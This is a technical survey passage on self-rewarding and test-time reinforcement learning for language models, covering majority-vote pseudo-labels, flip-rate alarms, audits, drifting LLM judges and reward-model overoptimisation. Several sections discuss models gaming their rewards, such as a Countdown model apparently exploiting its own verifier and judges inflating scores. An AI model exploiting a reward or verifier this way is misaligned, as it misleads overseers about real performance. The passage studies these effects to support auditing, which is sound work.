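On many benchmarks, answers with a higher majority share are more often right. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) treats this as a built-in advantage of voting and finds that higher agreement scores reliably go with higher accuracy on MATH. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive rank correlation between majority share and a correct majority in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark it tested, but the correlation never exceeded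 0.6.

The relationship between agreement and accuracy is weakest on hard questions. Self-rewarding training is meant for questions too hard to label, so results on easy benchmarks are a poor guide. In the same paper's tests on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when at least 80% of votes agreed, the majority was wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 50% for a smaller "nano" model. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) sorted hard science questions by agreement. In the group with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for a Qwen model and 28.6% for a Llama model, and the Llama model did better in its lowest-agreement group. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities also become much more common as benchmarks get harder.

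Those figures describe models that were not trained on their own votes. Training on votes weakens the signal further, because the reward then increases the majority share itself. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 twice, once with majority-vote rewards and once with true answers. The majority share rose much faster with majority-vote rewards, but accuracy did not improve to match.

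Some methods accept a pseudo-label only if the vote is decisive. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), for example, requires the votes to be concentrated and the leading answer to be well ahead of the runner-up. This rule removes labels that a second vote might have changed, but it still accepts a wrong answer if the vote is unanimous.

Entropy comes in two forms that behave differently. The first, answer entropy, measures how spread out the final answers are. It equals $-\sum_a s_a\ln s_a$, where $s_a$ is the share of rollouts that give answer $a$. It can distinguish cases with the same majority share. For example, the majority share is 0.5 both when ten rollouts split evenly between two answers and when five agree and the other five each give a different answer, but the entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 1.50 in the second. The lower value suggests two competing answers and the higher one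 suggests scattered guesses, but neither shows which answer is right.

Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, usually averaged over the response. Most tokens in a long solution are connecting words and routine algebra that the model predicts easily, so they dominate the average. According to *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, this is why mean token entropy failed to identify wrong answers. Measuring only at the answer did not help either. By the time the model writes the answer, its working has usually determined it, so the model's confidence is close to its maximum whether or not the working was sound.

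Weighting the votes by confidence has also had little success. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations improved significantly on a plain majority vote after correction for multiple comparisons. Token entropy is still worth logging because it falls sharply alongside the repetitive text and very short responses described in the previous section.

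### Tracking individual questions

Lin and colleagues argue that average scores don't show what happens to individual questions. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B with TTRL on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500, and logged each question's correct share throughout training. They sorted the questions into six outcomes by comparing each question's average correct share over the first three checkpoints with its average over the last five. The table defines these outcomes and gives the MATH-500 results for two of the models. The "marginal stable" row was calculated by subtraction.

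| Outcome | Correct share at the start and end | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | At least 70%, then at least 60% | 2.8% | 63.0% |
| Degraded | At least 50%, then down by over 20 points | 53.8% | 13.8% |
| Marginal degraded | 15% to 70%, then down by over 15 points | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Marginal stable | 15% to 70%, without such a fall | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Learned | Below 15%, then at least 50% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
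| Always wrong | Below 15%, then below 50% | 36.4% | 20.2% |

In a pooled analysis of the three models, TTRL made them worse on 21.6% of questions and taught them to answer 0.7%, a ratio of 31 to 1. Lin et al. conclude that TTRL mostly sharpens answers the model already had.

The pooled figure depends heavily on one model. It covers only AIME 2025 and MATH-500, and MATH-500 supplies 1,500 of the 1,590 pairs of question and model. The percentages for each model imply that 342 questions degraded on MATH-500, of which 269 were Llama's. For Qwen3-4B, four questions degraded and two were learned. (Lin and colleagues describe the 21.6% as a share of initially solvable questions, but these counts fit a share of all questions.)

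The ratio also depends on the thresholds. A fall of just over 20 points is enough for a question to count as degraded, but to count as learned it has to start below 15% and rise by more than 35 points. A question that improves from 20% to 90% is "marginal stable". The categories also overlap, although the paper calls them mutually exclusive. A fall from 90% to 65% is both "stable always right" and "degraded", and a fall from 75% to 58% fits no category. A fairer comparison would use the same size of change in both directions, or count how many pseudo-labels went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right.

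For Llama on MATH-500, the outcomes are also hard to reconcile with the test score. The correct share of the degraded questions fell by an average of 63 points. Together with the changes in the other categories, this implies that the average correct share over all 500 questions fell by about 36 points, to at most about 31%. But the same paper reports that Llama's score on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two figures should roughly agree, because TTRL trains on the questions it is tested on. The score may come from an earlier checkpoint than the outcomes do.

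*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports much smaller losses for the same model and benchmark, with a different training algorithm (online preference optimisation). After training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90% of the MATH-500 questions that its initial majority vote had got right, along with some new ones. The model lost some correct answers in both studies, but a loss of half the benchmark has not been shown to be typical of this kind of training.

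### Does a falling flip rate warn of wrong labels?

Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate as an early warning. For a batch, it is the share of questions whose majority answer differs from the previous vote. For question $i$, it is the share of the last $W$ votes that changed the pseudo-label $\hat a_i$:

$$\text{flip rate}_i^t=\frac1W\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t}\mathbf 1\big[\hat a_i^{\,s}\neq\hat a_i^{\,s-1}\big].$$

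They use a window of $W=5$. A question normally comes up once per pass through the data, so on MATH-500, where they trained for 30 passes, the window covers a sixth of the run. The flip rate is undefined in a single pass through a large dataset because no question gets a second vote. Engineers can still calculate it by repeatedly sampling votes on a fixed set of questions.

Lin et al. report that the flip rate peaks early, while right and wrong answers are still competing, and then collapses before the test score visibly drops. For Llama on MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of the responses while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it collapsed. They call the early period the "correct-answer extinction window" and argue that correct answers to a question rarely recover after the window closes.

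However, the flip rate also falls when the model settles on the right answer. The table shows this for a question with two possible answers and 5 rollouts per vote. The flip rate is the chance that two successive votes disagree if the model does not change between them.

| Probability of the leading answer | Flip rate | Label accuracy if that answer is right | Label accuracy if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
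| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 43% | 68% | 32% |
| 0.7 | 27% | 84% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 94% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 99% | 1% |

Arithmetic can also explain why the flip rate falls first. If each vote uses 65 rollouts instead of 5, the flip rate drops from 50% to about 10% as the leading answer's probability rises from 0.5 to only 0.6. Lin and colleagues voted with 64 rollouts, so their flip rate on any closely contested question should fall sharply well before the correct share has moved far in either direction.

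Lin and colleagues' evidence does not separate dangerous settling from harmless settling. Their curves showing correct answers disappearing cover only questions that ended up degraded or always wrong, and because those questions were chosen for their bad outcomes, the correct answer is bound to do worse at the end. They try to distinguish the two kinds of settling by checking whether a question's flip rate ever exceeded 0.3. But a question that was once contested and then settled on the right answer meets this criterion, while one that was unanimous and wrong from the start does not. In one comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, five versions of the training had very different flip-rate curves but nearly identical final scores. Lin and colleagues also warn that the signal is unreliable when the model is almost never right at the start.

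#### Settling in a controlled experiment

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied settling directly, in a setting simple enough for exact calculation. The models answered ten-option multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no reasoning. Each run trained on one question until some letter had a probability of 95%. The researchers continued training on some groups of questions, for 300 steps in total, and the model's answer later changed on none of the 1,792 settled questions in those groups. This supports Lin and colleagues' claim that settling is hard to reverse, at least for one-token answers, whether they are right or wrong.

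Hwang and colleagues also show that the outcome is usually decided long before the question settles. Let $\zeta_0$ be the initial gap between the scores of the two leading answers, $\eta$ the step size and $\bar\sigma$ a constant that adds up the noise of the votes. If each answer has its own parameters, the runner-up overtakes the leader with a probability of approximately

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma}\right),$$

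where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a simulated question with two close leaders, the runner-up won 30% of the time. By the time 90% of the runs had seen their last change of leader, most were still far from settling. A fall in the flip rate can therefore come before a fall in the score and still come after the outcome is decided.

In a real network the answers share parameters, so an update to one also moves the others. Hwang and colleagues measured these effects before training and simulated each run. Their simulations predicted whether the initial leader would win better than a regression on the gap, the largest probability and the entropy, even though they had fitted the regression to the actual outcomes. The simulations' Brier score, the mean squared error of a probability forecast, was lower by 0.057 to 0.084. The forecasts identify the questions that could still go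 either way, but not the right answer. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the initial leader was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions.

#### A fair test of an alarm

To show that the flip rate warns of trouble, researchers would need to test it on runs that collapse and runs that stay healthy, with the alarm threshold set on other runs. They could then report how often the alarm goes off in time before a collapse and how often it goes off in a healthy run. Lin and colleagues report neither rate. Their threshold of 0.3 was also the best of those they tried on MATH-500, judged by results that require the true answers, so the choice of threshold depended on labels. Estimating the false alarm rate takes many healthy runs. If an alarm stays silent in ten of them, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

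Kakati (2026) ran a test of this kind on image models in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, training encoders without labels on synthetic images. The underlying factors of the images were known, so he could measure when an encoder lost information it had learned. In nine of ten standard runs, the factors abruptly became harder to read from the encoder while the training loss kept falling. Eight of eleven label-free signals were better in the declining runs than in the runs that did not decline. The best combinations of signal and alarm method, chosen with hindsight, went off within ten epochs of the decline in only 9 of 26 cases, and they also went off in some runs with no decline. These encoders don't train on votes, so the rates don't apply to language models, but the same test design can be used for them.

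Alarms can pass such a test. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) used the early growth of a network's value estimates to predict divergence in reinforcement learning for simulated robots. The prediction used only data from before any run had failed, and a classifier trained on the other random seeds scored each seed. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a failing run ranks above a healthy one, was 0.78 on one task (interval 0.66 to 0.89) and 0.98 on another. The flip rate has no comparable result yet.

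### Calibrating the signals with a small audit

An audit can turn a label-free signal into an estimate of accuracy. For a flip-rate alarm on individual questions, researchers apply a fixed rule, such as a fall below 0.1 after a peak above 0.3, and then check a random sample of flagged and unflagged questions against reference labels. Suppose the rule flags 25% of the questions. Of 60 flagged questions in the audit, 27 have wrong pseudo-labels, and of 60 unflagged ones, 9 do. The estimated share of wrong labels is then

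$$0.25\times0.45+0.75\times0.15=0.225.$$

The alarm flags half of these wrong labels and 18% of the correct ones ($0.25\times0.55/0.775$), so its Youden index is about 0.32. It is useful for choosing which questions to check, but using it as a filter would discard more right labels than wrong ones, because 55% of the flagged labels are right. These rates are rough because, with 60 labels per group, the two error shares have margins of about 13 and 9 percentage points.

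Researchers can calibrate majority share in the same way, by estimating label accuracy separately for high, middle and low shares. They could then estimate accuracy at a later checkpoint by counting the questions in each group and applying the accuracy measured for that group.

This shortcut fails as soon as training sharpens the answers. Take 100 questions from the invented training set in the section on audit size, with 50 in the top group, 30 in the middle and 20 at the bottom, and 80 correct pseudo-labels. During training, 20 questions move from the middle group to the top, 10 from the bottom to the top, and 5 from the bottom to the middle, with no change in any pseudo-label. If right and wrong labels move in proportion, the groups now look like this:

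| Majority share | Questions | Right labels | True accuracy | Accuracy by the old calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 80 | 68 | 85% | 96% |
| 40% to 75% | 15 | 10 | 67% | 80% |
| Below 40% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 40% |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% | 91% |

The old calibration shows an 11-point improvement that never happened. If some labels had also become wrong, the old calibration could have hidden the loss. A new audit of 60 questions from a large top group would expose the problem. If 51 of the 60 labels are right, the Wilson interval is 74% to 92%, which excludes the old figure of 96%.

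Experiments confirm that the relationship between agreement and accuracy depends on how a model was trained. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) compared models trained in different ways on problems unlike their training data. As the majority share rose from 60%, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 60% to 89% under one training method, but fell from 53% to 43% under another, which minimised a forward KL divergence. A team that applied the first model's calibration to the second would put more trust in its less accurate labels.

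Forecasts made before training have a similar weakness. Hwang and colleagues' predictions were too extreme for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B and too cautious for Qwen2.5-7B, so a correction fitted to one model would have made the predictions for another worse. The initial leader also won less often when many questions were trained together, falling from 83% of the time with separate training to 68% when 64 questions shared parameters. In one of the small networks that Ding studied, a coupling that protected against collapse fell from 0.42 to 0.07 of its reference strength within the first pass through the data, so a forecast from the initial network was far too optimistic.

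With enough labels, researchers can train a classifier instead of calibrating one signal at a time. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a small verifier on labelled solutions and uses the verifier's uncertainty to select more precise pseudo-labels. Researchers still need to check the verifier's error rates repeatedly, using labels it was not trained on.

In mathematics, recalibration adds little work to an audit schedule, because a script can recompute each group's accuracy from the votes and reference answers that the fixed audit set already supplies at every checkpoint. Between audits, the signals that need no labels can show when to audit sooner. A jump in the majority share or a collapse in the flip rate is a good reason to do so, and the extra labels should go mainly to questions whose answers have just settled. A steady, low flip rate doesn't justify delaying an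 audit, because it also occurs when a model has already settled on wrong answers.

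## Checking rewards that a model gives as a judge

On open-ended tasks, such as writing a letter of complaint, the model can't take a majority vote over its responses, so the rewards come from its own judgements. The log has no pseudo-labels or majority shares, and the reference is usually a person's preference. Measuring the accuracy of the rewards means finding how often the judge ranks responses in the same order as people do, and whether that agreement holds after training has changed both the responses and the judge.

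### Measuring agreement between a judge and people

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs that the judge orders the same way people do. Suppose people rank four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the judge scores them 4, 5, 3 and 2. The judge reverses A and B but orders the other five pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 83%.

Rank correlations summarise the same comparison on a scale from −1 to 1. Kendall's $\tau$ subtracts the reversed pairs from the correct ones and divides by the total, which gives $(5-1)/6=0.67$. Without ties, it always equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. Spearman's $\rho$ uses the difference $d_i$ between each response's two positions:

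$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times2}{4\times15}=0.8.$$

Judges that score out of 5 often produce ties. If the judge had given both A and B a 5, pairwise accuracy would be 100% with the tie left out, 92% with it counted as half right and 83% with it counted as wrong. Readers therefore need to know how ties were counted to interpret a published accuracy figure.

Some judges accept or reject single responses, and then agreement can be high by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

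$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides gave verdicts independently at their usual rates. Suppose people accept 80 of 100 responses, and the judge accepts 72 of those 80 and 13 of the other 20. They agree on 79 responses. The agreement expected by chance is $0.80\times0.85+0.20\times0.15=71\%$, so $\kappa$ is 0.28. A judge that accepted everything would agree with people on 80 responses but have a $\kappa$ of 0. The first judge's Youden index is similar to its $\kappa$, at 0.25, but is calculated with people's verdicts as the truth. Kappa is symmetric between the two sides, so it can also measure how well two people agree.

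### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tracked how well a model judged responses over several rounds of training. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written instructions and examples of judging. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and gave each one three scores out of 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The resulting model judged the responses in the next round.

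To test the judge, they used held-out instructions for which people had ranked several human-written responses.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Exact match of the whole ranking | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction data only | 65.1% | 10.1% | 0.253 |
| With judging examples added | 78.7% | 13.1% | 0.279 |
| After one round of self-rewarding | 80.4% | 14.3% | 0.331 |
| After two rounds | 81.7% | 14.3% | 0.349 |

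Most of the improvement came from the judging examples, which relied on human rankings. Self-rewarding added only 3 points of pairwise accuracy. The held-out set had 541 examples with an average of 2.85 ranked responses per instruction. That probably means about 190 instructions, which gives each accuracy a margin of error of roughly 4 to 6 points. The margin is smaller for the difference between models tested on the same pairs, but a 3-point rise could still be partly luck.

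The measures are also hard to reconcile. Without ties, a pairwise accuracy of 81.7% on one set of responses would give a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.63, but the reported value is 0.324. If every instruction had three responses and no ties, at least 45% of the rankings would match exactly. Ties are the most likely explanation, but the paper's definition of pairwise accuracy does not mention them.

The result was encouraging in 2024 because it suggested that a model could become a better judge without more human labels. However, the test used human-written responses, while in training the model judged its own. The model's responses also changed over the two rounds, and their average length on the AlpacaEval benchmark grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters or tokens (the paper does not give the unit).

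### Judges that drift

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) compared judges' judgements of a model's responses with GPT-4's. It started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested both ordinary self-rewarding and a version that also trained the judge. In that version, the model acted as a "meta-judge", choosing the better of two of its own judgements.

The test used two kinds of pair. For the first, GPT-4 compared two responses in both orders, and only the 170 pairs that got the same verdict both times were kept. For the second, each judge picked the best and worst of seven responses, and GPT-4 then compared those two. Ties count as half right in the agreement figures.

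| Judge | Pairs that GPT-4 selected | Pairs that the judge selected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding, round 1 | 56.5% | 55.2% |
| Ordinary self-rewarding, round 4 | 53.0% | 64.4% |
| With judge training, round 1 | 56.5% | 60.1% |
| With judge training, round 4 | 57.4% | 64.5% |

The ordinary judge's accuracy did not improve on the first kind of pair, where the judges did little better than guessing and each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. On the second kind, the ordinary judge's accuracy rose by 9 points. These pairs are closer to what DPO trains on, but they change with the judge, so accuracy can rise because the pairs are easier.

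The version with judge training also developed a bias towards high scores. Given two judgements of the same response, the meta-judge preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these choices made the judge score more generously. When successive judges scored the same responses, the average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, an increase that came entirely from the judge. An engineer watching the average reward in a training log could easily have mistaken this increase for better responses.

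High scores also make responses harder to tell apart. The agreement figures with and without ties imply that the judge tied about 10% of the GPT-4-selected pairs after the first round and 22% after the fourth. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement did not last.

Later results differ on whether self-judging keeps working. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a self-judging model's win rate, adjusted for response length, fell from 26.7% to 24.0% over the rounds. The ordinary self-rewarding model in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* improved from 26.9% to 35.5%, although its training included a rule favouring shorter responses when scores were close. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) replaced the model's own verdicts with those of external judges. A 6-billion-parameter judge gave about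 the same performance as self-judging, while a 13-billion-parameter one gave much better results, which suggests that the self-judge had limited training.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), however, had models judge individual steps of mathematical solutions and found that their judging improved along with their mathematics, without new judging examples. A step of algebra is right or wrong regardless of style, so the judge has fewer irrelevant features to reward.

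A judge can keep changing after its accuracy levels off. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) reports that a judge's pairwise accuracy levelled off early in training, while its calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it was right, kept changing. The researchers therefore chose the final judge by calibration.

#### Self-preference

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as the tendency of language models to favour their own responses when judging. Measuring it requires an independent opinion, because the model's own response may be better. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) uses judges from several other model families to separate deserved preferences from undeserved ones on a news-summary task. Hiding who wrote each response is not enough to remove the bias.

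In self-rewarding training, every candidate usually comes from the same model. If the judge added half a point to all of them, GRPO would subtract it with the group average, and the order of the responses in a DPO pair would not change. A judge's bias toward its own model's responses affects training when some of them receive a larger bonus than others, for instance because they contain phrases the model often uses. A test that only compares the model's responses with other models' responses doesn't measure these differences, which matter most for training. Auditors can look for them by checking whether the judge's choices differ from people's more often on pairs where only one response has the model's typical style.

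### Why a fixed preference set can mislead

Suppose the longer response is better in 80% of the pairs in a fixed preference set, and the judge always chooses the longer one. Its accuracy is 80%. Training against this judge produces longer and longer responses, until the extra length is usually padding and the judge is right on only 45% of new pairs. Its accuracy on the fixed set is still 80%, because neither the judge nor those pairs have changed.

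*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, calls the difference between these two accuracies the reward-model generalisation gap. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model too simple to represent human preferences exactly can only approximate them, and that the best approximation depends on which responses it has to score. Even with unlimited comparisons of early responses, training can therefore produce the wrong reward model for later ones, and the gap can remain.

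*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, provides evidence that a reward model works better when it matches the model being trained. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good results in training. Results were significantly worse when the reward model was built from a different base model than the model being trained, or had learned from different prompts.

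#### Overoptimisation against a trusted score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had earlier measured the effect with a second, trusted reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then trained a language model to maximise the proxy score and recorded the gold score during training.

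The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $d$ measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The gold score returns to its starting level at $e$, or about 2.7, times that distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula probably fails very close to the starting point.

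The two scores also diverge before the peak, while training is still raising the true reward, so a gap between them doesn't by itself show that the peak has passed. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, some of each increase in the proxy comes from selecting favourable noise, so the proxy rises faster than the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves the word "overoptimisation" for the stage at which more proxy reward means less true reward.

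Proxy models that were larger or trained on more comparisons were more robust. Weak evidence also suggested that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons were equally robust, whatever their size. A fixed test set can therefore help in choosing a judge, although it cannot show when training has continued too long.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that optimise preferences directly, such as DPO, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. The proxy in the 2022 experiment was frozen, but in self-rewarding training the judge changes along with the model, so a score of 4.7 in one round and 4.1 in another may not reflect the same standard. Engineers can score samples from every checkpoint with both a saved copy of the original judge and a separate judge that training never uses. The separate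 judge should come from another model family if possible. Gao and colleagues note that reward models can be substantially correlated, so a related judge may reward the same mistakes.

### Auditing fresh pairs

A useful audit samples new pairs of responses from the current model, using the same prompts and sampling settings as training. People compare the responses in each pair without seeing the judge's scores. The judge should evaluate each pair in both orders, because many judges favour the response in a particular position.

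When accuracy on fresh pairs falls, either the judge has become worse or the pairs have become harder. Scoring old and new responses with both the old and the new judge separates these causes. The table gives invented pairwise accuracies.

| | Responses from step 0 | Responses from step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from step 0 | 78% | 68% |
| Judge from step 500 | 80% | 62% |

The accuracy of the rewards that the run receives has fallen from 78% to 62%, though a test on the original responses would show a 2-point improvement. The original judge is 10 points less accurate on the new responses because they are harder to judge, and the changes to the judge lower accuracy by another 6 points. Human verdicts on the old responses can be reused, so only the step-500 pairs need new labels. With 250 of these pairs, each from a different prompt, the 62% estimate has a margin of error of 6 points. If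 a stronger model replaces the human raters, its errors need the correction described in the section on reference labels.

#### Close pairs

Close pairs are hard to label, and keeping only pairs on which GPT-4 gives the same verdict in both orders tends to remove them. They still matter, because training can treat small differences in score as large ones. If half of a group's responses score 4.7 and half score 4.8, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and +1, as if the scores had been 1 and 5. When a judge's scores have bunched near the maximum, noise can therefore produce updates as large as those from real differences. This problem is specific to algorithms that divide by the standard deviation. DPO on the best and worst responses mostly avoids close pairs until the whole group becomes similar.

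A simple check is to stratify the sampled pairs by the gap between the judge's two scores. Suppose the judge is right on 92% of pairs with a large gap, 75% with a medium gap and 55% with a small one. If these make up 40%, 35% and 25% of all pairs, overall accuracy is 77%. If the shares later shift to 10%, 30% and 60%, overall accuracy drops to 65%, even though the judge's accuracy at each gap size hasn't changed. An audit of only the large-gap pairs would miss this drop, because it would give 92% both times.

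#### Checking every sample where answers exist

When a task has known answers, researchers can check the judge's reward for every response against them without letting the answers influence training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with rewards from a separate, frozen 26-billion-parameter judge. The training code also compared all 25,600 responses with an answer key but gave the result no weight in the reward.

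The judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the share of correct responses throughout the run, so there was no sign that the model had learned to exploit the judge. When only one of eight responses to a question was correct, the judge ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. This ranking affects GRPO training more than a constant error in the scores does.

The judge did worse on a second run limited to problems that the model usually failed. Its average stated probability of a correct answer was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. On the full training set, it had slightly underestimated how often answers were correct, so a single calibration figure would not have predicted this error. Audits should therefore report results by difficulty. The experiment used one random seed per reward, and both researchers work at FuturixAI, the company that built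 the judge.

### Self-verification on Countdown

He et al. tested models that judged their own work on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Finding an expression can take many attempts, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote a solution, then answered a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct. This yes-or-no answer became the reward. A separate program calculated the true reward for comparison.

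Reward accuracy fell until about step 200, then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising. Both models also solved more validation puzzles than when the reward was the average log-probability of their own tokens. He et al. attribute the dip to the model trying to exploit the verifier, and take the recovery as evidence that it was learning to solve the puzzles.

The rising true reward supports the second claim, but reward accuracy can recover without any improvement in the verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and 80% of incorrect ones. If 20% of the solutions are correct, reward accuracy is $0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.2=0.35$. If the model improves to 60% correct, reward accuracy rises to 0.65 with the same verifier. An accuracy just above 0.5 is also low for a yes-or-no verdict. Separate error rates for correct and incorrect solutions would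 show whether the verifier had become more lenient, more discerning or neither.

He and colleagues group self-verification with external checks such as compilers. But a language model can make mistakes when it checks arithmetic, and in this experiment the model's parameters were changing throughout.

The judge's reliability also depended on the prompt. With the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, training succeeded with only one of two verification prompts. The instruction-tuned version worked with both, starting above 60% accuracy and finishing above 80%. Yuan and colleagues had seen a similar effect with preferences. The same model had a pairwise accuracy of 65.1% with their scoring prompt and 26.6% with another five-point prompt. Engineers should therefore treat the prompt as part of the judge, audit it before training, and record any change to it.

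### When people disagree

Arithmetic can settle whether a Countdown answer is correct, but two careful people can disagree about open-ended writing without either being mistaken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes this ambiguity from ordinary labelling errors, citing a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. Asking the same people to judge some pairs again helps to distinguish ambiguity from error. Raters who reverse their own verdicts are uncertain or careless, whereas raters who stick to their verdicts and still disagree with each other have different preferences.

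Disagreement between people limits how high a judge's pairwise accuracy can be. Suppose everyone prefers the same response in a third of the pairs, 80% of people do in another third, and 60% do in the rest. A judge that always chose the more popular response would match a randomly chosen person only 80% of the time, so an accuracy of 76% would be close to the best possible. Without an estimate of this limit, the judge would seem to be wrong on about a quarter of the pairs.

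A majority vote among raters gives each pair of responses a single label, which may be unreliable. If 60% of people prefer one response, a panel of three will choose the other about 35% of the time. Yuan and colleagues used three raters per comparison in their human evaluation, all of them researchers on the project. For contested pairs, it is more informative to collect more human verdicts and compare the judge's stated confidence with the share of people who prefer each response.

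Average accuracy can also hide whose preferences the judge has learned. If the judge agrees with 85% of the verdicts from a group that makes up four fifths of the raters, and 45% of those from the remaining fifth, its overall accuracy is 77%. Training on its rewards would then move the model away from what the smaller group wants on most of the pairs that group judged. Reporting accuracy by group shows this, but it can't settle how much weight each group's preferences should have, because that is a choice about what the model is for.

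## When reward accuracy fails to predict performance

The checks described so far rest on the assumption that more accurate rewards produce a better model. But experiments in mathematics show that some models improved when their rewards were random or nearly always wrong, and that perfectly accurate rewards can leave a model unchanged.

### Gains from wrong pseudo-labels

He and colleagues tested a bad case with the 32 questions they had selected for wrong majority answers. They kept only questions on which more than 40% of the model's 64 responses agreed, so that the majority answer would seldom change during training. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own votes. After 100 steps, label accuracy stayed at zero while the majority share climbed towards 100%. Given the identity between label accuracy and reward accuracy, nearly all the later rewards must have been wrong, but the model's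 scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

Wilson, Huang and Huang attributed harmless updates on wrongly labelled questions to the other questions in the batch. That can't explain this run, because almost no question had a correct label. A small training set may change the model only locally, as He and colleagues suggest, but this would explain the lack of damage better than the gain. Formatting is a more likely source of the gain. A rollout must contain a readable answer to match any pseudo-label, even a wrong one, so the reward still favours finished, well-formatted responses, which base models often fail to produce. Work by Zhang and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, attributes early gains in this kind of training to learning the output format. A comparison run that rewarded any readable answer would show how much of the gain formatting explains.

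Their runs on single MATH-500 problems, described in the section on reference labels, suggest that training with inaccurate rewards can also improve performance by making the model more confident in general. Training on six problems where the most confident response was usually wrong corrected the model's answers to two others. On those two, the most confident response was usually right even while the model's default answer was wrong, so the increase in confidence moved the model to the right answer. The same increase should do harm on problems where confident responses tend to be wrong.

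Performance can also exceed initial label accuracy. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with TTRL for 100 passes through AIME 2024 and reached an average score of 68.1%. Before training, a majority vote among 1,024 of the model's responses scored only 50.8%. If the majority answers had never changed, training could have raised the score only to about that level, so some wrong labels must have become right. However, this is one of the model and benchmark combinations for which memorized answers are a concern.

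### Random and incorrect rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how little information a reward needs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 math questions, and varied only the rule for assigning rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | Rule for giving a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | The answer is correct | 29.1 points |
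| Majority vote | The answer matches the untrained model's most frequent answer among 64 | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect | The answer matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Format | The response has a non-empty answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

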